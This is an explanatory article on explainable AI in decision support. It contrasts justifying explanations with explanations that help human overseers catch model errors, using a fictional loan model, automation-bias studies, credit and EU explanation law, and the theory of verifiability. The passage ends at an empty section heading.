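# Explanations That Help People Catch a Model's Errors, and Explanations That Justify Its Decisions

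## Two purposes of an explanation: checking a decision and justifying it

A decision-support system is software that recommends or predicts while a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied such systems in settings that include lending, pretrial detention and sepsis treatment. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) note in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* that ethical and legal concerns are often reasons against full automation in such settings. The person therefore stays in charge, and part of the job is to notice when the software is wrong.

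Many systems show an explanation next to the recommendation. Lai and colleagues describe the hope that someone who can inspect the logic of a prediction will recognise when the prediction is unfair, nonsensical or unreliable. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) adds that a person might also find the reason for the error.

In ordinary English, "to explain" can mean to give reasons for a decision or to make a matter clear enough for someone else to judge. A justifying explanation gives reasons in favour of the system's output, whether or not the output is right. A checking explanation is designed to help a reader tell whether the output is right. Both may draw on the same facts about a case.

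### A loan application

In a fictional example, a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay). The model starts from a risk of 20%. It adds 15 percentage points for a missed payment, 10 for a short time in the current job and 8 for a high credit card balance. It subtracts 6 points for savings and 5 for a permanent employment contract. The result is 42%, which is above the 40% threshold for refusal, so the model recommends refusing the applicant. A loan officer makes the decision.

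A feature is a piece of information that the model uses as input, such as the card balance. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it pushed the model's output up or down in one case. For the bank's model, the scores are the points. Most machine-learning models do not just add up points, and the effect of one feature depends on the others, so researchers have to estimate the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of methods. Some delete or mask one input and measure how the output changes. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained.

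A third approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method reveals the applicant's features to the model one at a time and records how far the estimate moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages each feature's steps over all possible orders. The scores add up to the gap between the starting and final estimates, which is 22 points for this applicant.

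The averaging matters when features interact. If the model added a further 5 points whenever a missed payment and a short job tenure occurred together, whichever feature came later in the order would be credited with the extra 5 points. Each comes later in half of the orders, so the missed payment would score 17.5 and the job tenure 12.5. But deleting the missed payment would lower the estimate by 20 points. An attribution score is a feature's share of the credit for the output. Subtracting it gives the estimate without that feature only if the model adds its features up, as the bank's original model does.

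One way for the bank to show these scores to the officer is feature highlighting, which displays a small selection of the case's features and marks them as the ones that matter. The officer's screen might show the missed payment, the job tenure and the card balance in red but leave out the savings and the contract, which causes its own problems. A rationale is an explanation written in ordinary sentences, now usually by a language model. It can include things that were not inputs to the model it explains.

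### The same refusal, explained twice

Here is a rationale that justifies the recommendation: "This application should be refused. The applicant has missed a payment, has been in their current job for only seven months, and carries a high card balance." Every fact it gives matches the applicant's record, and the three features are the ones that raised the estimate. An officer who reads it will probably find the refusal reasonable.

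A checking explanation for the same case could look like this: "Estimated risk 42%, cut-off 40%. Missed payment in March, +15 (credit register; bank statement on file). Seven months in current job, +10 (payslip). Card balance, +8 (card statement). Savings, −6. Permanent contract, −5. If any one of the first three entries is wrong, the estimate falls below the cut-off." The officer now knows that the decision is close, which entries it depends on, and which document to check each one against. The payslip and card statement match the record, but the bank statement shows that the payment was missed because the bank failed to send the transfer, even though the applicant had the money. Without those 15 points, the estimated risk is 27%, and the model would recommend approval.

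The model calculated correctly from a false entry, and the officer could discover the error only from a document that the model never received. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) includes this possibility in its formal description of oversight. It represents the overseer as a rule that takes in the case, the model's prediction and whatever the person knows beyond the model's inputs, and returns either "accept" or "reject". The checking explanation was useful because it showed the officer where to apply that extra knowledge.

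Much of the field has built explanations that justify decisions. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares the usual design to a friend called Bluster, who always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. A person who disagrees with Bluster gets little further help. Miller calls this recommendation-driven decision support and argues that it does little to help people criticise either the system's answers or their own ideas. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the same pattern "recommend and defend".

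*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) draws an older distinction that is similar but not identical to this one. It separates descriptive explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. The justification of the loan refusal stays close to the model, so it would count as largely descriptive, even though it makes a one-sided case for refusal.

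Some evidence suggests that one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the system is right. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Explanations did not have this effect in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), where participants welcomed them and looked at them but accepted the system's recommendations about as often as before.

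### Counting errors in 100 cases

Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The error detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the person rejects.

Suppose the bank's model handles 100 applications and gives the wrong recommendation in 10 of them. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 90 correct decisions and catches none of the errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the same example to explain why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help. Their measure gives the cases the model gets wrong the same total weight as the cases it gets right. The officer who accepts everything then scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

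When there are only two options, approve and refuse, the number of correct decisions is 90, plus one for each wrong output that the officer rejects, minus one for each right output that the officer rejects. The table applies this to four imaginary situations.

| Situation | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Correct decisions | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
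| Officer accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| Sceptical officer, no explanation | 6 | 14 | 82 | 60% |
| Same officer, persuasive justification | 3 | 5 | 88 | 30% |
| Same officer, working checking explanation | 8 | 3 | 95 | 80% |

The justification raises the sceptical officer's accuracy from 82% to 88% and halves the error detection rate. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report that the explanation helped. The gain comes entirely from the officer deferring more often to a model that is usually right, and accepting every recommendation without reading anything would have raised accuracy further. Something like this may have happened in real experiments. In 2020 Lai and colleagues knew of no study that found a significant improvement in accuracy from explanations and could rule out, as the cause, participants' greater trust in a model more accurate than they were.

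Complementary performance means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. If the officer would get 80 applications right without the model, then 82 and 88 are both higher than the officer's score alone but lower than the model's. Only the 95 in the last row counts as complementary performance.

The error detection rate also needs a second figure beside it, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 10 errors but make only 10 correct decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, a model from psychology in which an observer searches for cues that something is wrong. The model separates how well the observer can tell signal from noise from how readily the observer raises the alarm. In the table, the justification mostly makes the officer less likely to object, while the checking explanation makes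 the officer better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

Experiments do not always keep these quantities separate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Some of the 22 also asked participants how much they trusted the system. But trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, so a person can trust a system a lot and rely on it little, or the reverse.

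Even a direct count of overreliance can overstate the model's influence. If the model wrongly recommends refusing an applicant whom the officer would have refused anyway, the officer is counted as overrelying on the model even though its advice didn't affect the decision. For this reason, most of the studies in the review had participants decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

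With more than two options, a person who catches an error must still find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from a system that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the system is right, and they do the task themselves when it is wrong, so their final accuracy still depends on their own skill. The one who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the system, and the one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

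All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs were wrong, which is not obvious for a forecast. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical features and the same recommendation, "unlikely to default". One borrower repays and the other does not. Judged by outcome, an officer who accepted both recommendations relied on the system correctly once and incorrectly once, even though nothing distinguished the two files. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the system wherever it can be expected to do better than the person would. The refusal in the earlier loan case was more plainly wrong because it rested on a false entry, and it would have been wrong even if the applicant had later defaulted.

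### Automation bias

Psychologists studying aviation and healthcare called overreliance on machines "automation bias" long before modern AI. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, as when the officer refuses the applicant because the model wrongly recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip that the model did not flag.

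*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing mistakes. The software reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. Participants also missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to give a warning than when they had no software, which suggests they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe.

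*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. An officer shows the weak form by never opening the bank statement, and the strong form by reading it and still refusing the loan. A checking explanation could plausibly reduce the weak form because it makes the evidence quicker to find, but it is harder to see how it would reduce the strong form.

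Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier work which found that people are more likely to trust an automated system too much when it is harder to verify that the system is working correctly. Their own review of 35 studies suggests that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions. Algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would have accepted from a human, causes the opposite error, underreliance.

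### Faithfulness, verifiability and persuasiveness

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed. Verifiability is how well it lets a reader determine whether the output is correct. Persuasiveness, which many papers call plausibility, is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as independent of both the model's correctness and the explanation's faithfulness.

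The justification in the loan case is persuasive and reasonably faithful, but it doesn't help the officer find the bank's mistake. A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking because it contains too much information. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model with all its numerical weights displayed. The weights are exactly what the model used, but nobody could work through them to confirm one answer.

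An explanation can also be verifiable without being faithful. Suppose a language model writes a rationale for the refusal, noting that the applicant declared a higher salary than the payslip shows. The credit model never saw the payslip, so the rationale is a false account of where the 42% came from. But the officer can compare the two figures in a minute, and the result bears on the decision. Fok and Weld liken such cases to people who reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it. A listener can check the argument even though it doesn't describe how they found the answer.

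An explanation, such as a smooth sentence about "signs of financial strain", can also convince people when it is neither faithful nor checkable. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image classifiers, found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) considers a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. Language models have made the problem more pressing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train them favours explanations that sound right over ones that accurately describe the model.

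Fok and Weld conclude that for a single, isolated decision, faithfulness is less important than verifiability. This holds for the payslip rationale, where the explanation supplies evidence about the applicant. It holds less well when a check depends on how the model used its inputs, as with the bank error, because the check then needs a faithful account of what those inputs did. The officer reversed that refusal because the attribution put the missed payment at 15 points. If the true contribution had been 1 point, removing the false entry would have left the risk at 41%, still above the cut-off, and the officer would have overturned a recommendation that still stood.

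### One wrong output and a faulty model

Catching one wrong output is a different task from finding a systematic fault. Suppose the bank's model counts job tenure from the date of the latest contract, and a hospital issues new contracts to staff who return from parental leave. A nurse who has worked there for twelve years appears in the data with seven months, and the model adds 10 points. An officer who knows about this practice can correct her file, but the model will add the same 10 points for the next nurse, whose officer may not know. If the fault causes 4 wrong refusals in every 100 applications, an officer who catches all 4 does well on every measure in the table, but the model will produce about 4 more in the next 100.

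To find the fault itself, someone has to compare many files and ask how the model uses job tenure in general. Explanations must be faithful for that work, because it examines the model rather than the applicant. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions for this reason, and think that explanations may be better suited to debugging a model or auditing it for a regulator. Punzi and colleagues similarly write that the overseer's goal is to identify undesired behaviour rather than to diagnose it. Lai and colleagues suggested starting instead from decisions already known to be wrong, and using the explanations to criticise the logic behind them.

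The failed transfer, by contrast, is almost no help to an auditor. The model treated a recorded missed payment as a sign of risk, which is probably what the bank wants, and removing the feature because of this one applicant might well make the model worse.

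## What laws ask of explanations: reasons for the person affected, means of checking for the overseer

The applicant, like the loan officer, has a claim to an explanation, and for the applicant a justification may be the right kind. An applicant told only that they were refused cannot tell whether to dispute an entry in their credit record, pay down a card or try another lender. The bank needs reasons too, because it may have to defend the refusal to a regulator or a court. A duty to state reasons also makes it harder to refuse people on grounds the law forbids, such as race. Reasons serve these purposes even if they never help anyone catch an error before the decision.

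### Principal reasons in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, including the "principal reason(s)". *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes a passage that bars lenders from simply citing their internal standards or a failing credit score. The Act is an anti-discrimination law, but Congress also wanted it to educate borrowers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a passage from the Act's legislative history saying that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

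*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how this relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also covers decisions that software and a person make together. If a score falls into a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan after a separate assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment.

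The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful, but it requires little that would help anyone verify the decision. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but it doesn't require a specific number. In the loan example, "missed payment, length of employment, card balance" would probably comply, though the applicant would still have to work out which payment the bank meant.

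In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse missing reasons by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. A 2023 circular added that lenders could not rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those were not the actual reasons, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give actual reasons, because the regulation and its commentary require it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, in effect since July 2026, but they concern other matters, such as liability for policies that look neutral but disadvantage one group.

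Colorado has gone further towards letting applicants check decisions themselves. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant could then find, for example, a missed payment that was recorded by mistake.

### Choosing which reasons to give

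Regulation B does not define "principal", but its commentary suggests two methods for picking reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender lists the features on which the applicant falls furthest below a group's average. The group can be either people who barely passed or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

The two methods can give different results. The table applies them to the bank's fictional model, using invented averages. A positive gap means the feature counted more against this applicant than against the average member of the group.

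| Feature | This applicant | Average, barely approved | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +15 | +13 | 2 | +3 | 12 |
| Job tenure | +10 | +6 | 4 | +5 | 5 |
| Card balance | +8 | +5 | 3 | +4 | 4 |
| Savings | −6 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Permanent contract | −5 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Estimated risk | 42% | 39% | 3 | 25% | 17 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method lists job tenure and card balance, and the second lists the missed payment and job tenure. The first method leaves out the missed payment because most applicants who barely pass have one too. But the missed payment is the false entry, and an applicant who receives the first list has no reason to look for it. A notice with three reasons would include it under either method. If the model used hundreds of features, the bank would have to make many more such choices.

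Barocas and colleagues argue that every explanation that shows only some of a model's features depends on choices like these. They compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." Principal reasons work more like a justification, since they tell people what counted against them. Counterfactuals offer recourse, or practical guidance on how to get a different result next time. These aims can conflict because the easiest thing to change may have mattered little to the decision. A counterfactual that mentions only that could conceal a decision that depended largely on something the person cannot change, such as race.

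Finding the smallest change also requires measuring different features on a common scale. In one lender's data, a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's to $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. A change in a feature also doesn't always correspond to something a person can do. Someone told to earn more might move to a better-paid job, lose their length of employment and be rejected again. If the notice never mentioned length of employment, they had no warning. Even a notice that mentions it may not indicate whether more or less time in a job is better, because a model could favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more.

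The lender makes these choices, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. It could describe how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, without mentioning that a cheaper loan was possible. Lenders could offer many alternatives or let applicants experiment with the model, but this might reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

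### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, but it doesn't define "meaningful" or "logic". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear indications that this information was wrong.

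That court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the company told her. The Court of Justice instead required a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

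The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Under the ruling, the necessary amount of detail depends on the case. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may then also depend on an official to find out whether the company's account is true.

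The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions may apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. The safeguards cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it. An applicant whose officer nearly always follows the score may therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation than one whose officer thinks independently. It is unclear from the phrase "draws strongly" how much reliance is enough.

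Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken", but does not define "main elements". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, however much a loan officer contributed.

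### Legal justification in place of technical explanation

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong kind to give consumers. The argument is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a result, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but the written judgment sets out facts, law and argument, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's neural activity. Górski thinks technical explanations of a model often resemble a description of that activity.

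A refused applicant should instead receive the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. A judge who consults an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by citing only a credit score either. Górski also cites earlier experiments in which prospective users, including lawyers, saw texts with the passages that mattered most to a model highlighted and were unsure how to interpret them. A bank that provides such output can formally comply with the law without making the applicant any better able to act, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction".

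This is a good argument against sending raw attribution scores to the public, but a weaker one for separating the justification of a decision from how the decision was made. Górski describes justification as external and persuasive, but a persuasive letter can hide the real reason. The losing side can challenge a judge's written reasons on appeal, where a higher court compares them with the record. A bank's letter gets similar scrutiny only if the applicant has enough information to challenge it. Credit models also rely on correlations, such as those involving the age of a car, that may have no supporting argument, and a writer required to give one might invent it.

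Language models make such invention easy. Górski suggests that these models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of technical tools, but notes that the models can present false information as fact, and plans to add a layer of logical rules. Regulation B's phrase "actual reasons" and the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" both guard against invented reasons, because they tie the defence of a decision to how the lender reached it. Under either rule, a bank can use a legal justification to change how it presents its reasons, but not to replace them with better-sounding ones.

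### Rules that depend on a reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act protects applicants through the person who oversees the system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "disregard, override or reverse" it. They must also be in a position to remain aware of automation bias, although an officer who is aware of it could still approve every recommendation. The article does not define "effectively" or set an error detection rate, and it mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something that might help.

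Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

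The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. That date is unchanged in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The right to an explanation therefore formally took effect sixteen months before the duty to design Annex III systems so that people can oversee them. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in the meantime, because the postponed provisions include most of Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system.

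A condition in US medical law comes closer to describing a checking explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must, among other things, let clinicians "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not "rely primarily" on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also wants the output to highlight relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing or unusual data.

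A clinician could use that information to notice that a recommendation rests on an outdated blood test, or that the developers validated the software on much younger patients. But the condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do and how its maker intends them to use it. The statute does not specify how often clinicians must catch a wrong recommendation. Makers also have an incentive to present their software as reviewable, because doing so may let them avoid FDA review, even if clinicians then accept the recommendations without examining them.

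### One explanation for two readers

If a bank used its list of principal reasons to satisfy all these rules, the officer would see a one-sided case for refusal before making the decision. The list is an obvious candidate for a single text because US lenders must produce it anyway. But it contains only what counted against the applicant, which makes sense in a letter about a refusal, and leaves out the savings, the permanent contract and the threshold.

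The explanation that helps the officer check a decision also works fairly well for the applicant. In the loan example, the applicant already knows that the money was in the account, while the officer has to find this out from a bank statement. From an entry that reads "missed payment in March, source: credit register", the applicant can see what to dispute and the officer can see what to look up. They can also see this from the kind of comparison that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, such as what the result would have been without the missed payment.

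Other parts of the officer's version are harder to share with the applicant. The bank may want to keep the points and the threshold secret, and some checks could involve confidential fraud reports or other people's data. Many applicants would also need help to understand the points. Górski doubts that any single explanation can suit developers, auditors, analysts and clients, whose knowledge and purposes differ. The two versions can still draw on one record of the data, their sources and their effects. The officer needs the whole record before deciding, while the applicant needs the grounds for the refusal afterwards, with enough detail to identify and correct a false entry.

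### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), objects to relying on human reviewers at all. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are largely unable to perform the oversight that the policies assign to them; for example, they may follow wrong advice. Second, the policies legitimise the algorithms anyway. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial system by saying that a human has the final say, and when the system causes harm, the blame can fall on that human instead of on the agency or the vendor. A loan officer who misses the false entry could be blamed in this way, even if the bank had shown the officer only three features in red.

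One reply to Green is that people in such systems do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for the result. An officer who rarely detects a wrong score can still listen to an applicant. These roles are a reason to keep a person involved, but they do not answer Green's objection where a law relies on that person to find mistakes.

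A second reply is that poor oversight may be the fault of the design. If officers fail because the screen hides the evidence or because they have two minutes per file, a rule like Article 14 gives a regulator grounds to demand a better system. Without the rule, the bank could keep the model and drop the officer. But a bank can claim effective oversight without having measured it. Green's own proposal would address this by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify that use and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. A bank under a similar rule could give its officers files with known errors and count how many they catch.

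## When an explanation can reveal an error: the theory of verification

If a bank tested its officers on files with known errors, their results would depend partly on what the system's explanations let them check. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves an individual decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the system's answer.

### Checking a path through a maze

Their clearest example is a maze, where the system answers yes or no to whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can believe the answer, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws its path, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than solving the maze, which also requires exploring dead ends.

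Suppose a person needs ten minutes to solve a maze and half a minute to check a path, and the system draws a valid path in 70 of 100 mazes. Checking every path takes 50 minutes and solving the other 30 mazes takes 300, so the person finishes in 350 minutes instead of 1,000. If the person sometimes fails to solve a maze, accuracy improves too, because 70 of the answers are now certain. Accuracy can improve even if the system makes more mistakes than the person.

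Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was slow to find. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. With 20 points there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the colours, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and finding a solution probably takes exponential time. The analogy is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. For a decision-support system, the relevant gap is between the effort a reader needs to solve the problem and the effort they need to check an answer.

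A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none, because there may be another route. When the system answers "no", it has no path to draw.

In lending, by contrast, an explanation tends to be better at revealing an error than at confirming a decision. The bank statement proved that the missed payment was a false entry, but finding every entry correct would not have proved that the applicant would default. Fok and Weld similarly think that explanations based on features can rarely confirm a real-world decision but may be better at exposing a fatal flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung.

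### From mazes to loans

Most tasks are harder to verify than a maze. No explanation helps when the outcome is unrelated to the available information or when the system's errors are random. For tasks between these extremes, a partial explanation can be enough. If the system draws 90% of the path through a maze, for example, the person only has to find the rest.

A complete path can also be useless if the question changes. Suppose a maze has three exits and the system recommends the nearest one. A path to that exit doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each of the three exits, though they did not test this. People would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

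Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they allow verification. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted phrases in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, because the verdict may be elsewhere in the text. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer loves the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible.

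Psychologists have found a similar difference in how groups solve problems. Fok and Weld cite work by Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who showed that a group working on a mathematical problem needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it. Laughlin and John Adamopoulos had earlier set four conditions for demonstrating an answer. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information to reach a solution. Members who can't solve the problem must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the one who can must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

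Fok and Weld place loan decisions among the tasks that may have no demonstrable answer. A loan file fails the condition about information, because nothing in it settles whether the applicant will repay. But some parts of the decision do have demonstrable answers. For example, an officer who sees the right document can tell whether the applicant missed a payment in March. An explanation can therefore help people verify the inputs to a forecast even when nobody can verify the forecast itself.

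### When a convincing rationale is no evidence

A reader who can't verify an answer may still learn something from the explanation. How much depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing such an explanation if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the answer is right:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

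Suppose a system is right in 70% of cases. It writes a rationale for every answer, and the reader finds 90% of the rationales convincing for both right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio of a convincing rationale is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so after reading one, the probability that the answer is right is still 70%.

Now suppose the reader can check the explanation, and it passes the check for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 21 to 3, or 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87.5%. The table shows both situations for 100 answers.

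| What the reader finds | Right answers (of 70) | Wrong answers (of 30) | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale is convincing | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Rationale is unconvincing | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Explanation passes the check | 63 | 9 | 87.5% |
| Explanation fails the check | 7 | 21 | 25% |

A reader who rejects answers with unconvincing rationales catches 3 of the 30 errors, while a reader who rejects answers whose explanations fail the check catches 21. Each reader also rejects 7 right answers.

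In practice, readers rarely know the ratio, because they see only the rationale for the answer the system gave. The rationale it would have written for the opposite answer might have sounded just as good.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles this calculation. In it, 162 people judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 70% of the answers were right. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported averages.

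| Material | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Justification | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but people who read justifications were much worse at catching errors. Their trust in what they read was partly reasonable, because the instructions told them that a different AI would check the answer. Contrary to its instructions, the model also sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, so its explanations probably had a ratio slightly above 1. The paragraphs saved time while still leaving the judgement to the reader. When the answer required a list or a summary, people were more accurate with the full article than with the justifications,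 and possibly than with the paragraphs.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved that an explanation computed only from a case's features and the model's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who already has both, because it adds no new information. Such explanations can still help real people because they do not extract everything from the information in front of them.

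Guo and colleagues applied this to biopsy decisions, using patient records and chest X-rays. Perfect use of the features would have raised the score by about a quarter compared with ignoring them. The explanations alone could have produced much less of this gain, although similar past cases offered more than feature attributions did. The proof does not cover explanations that add new information, such as the bank statement in the loan case. The statement was not an input to the credit model, so it could have helped even an ideal loan officer who had seen all the model's data.

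### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

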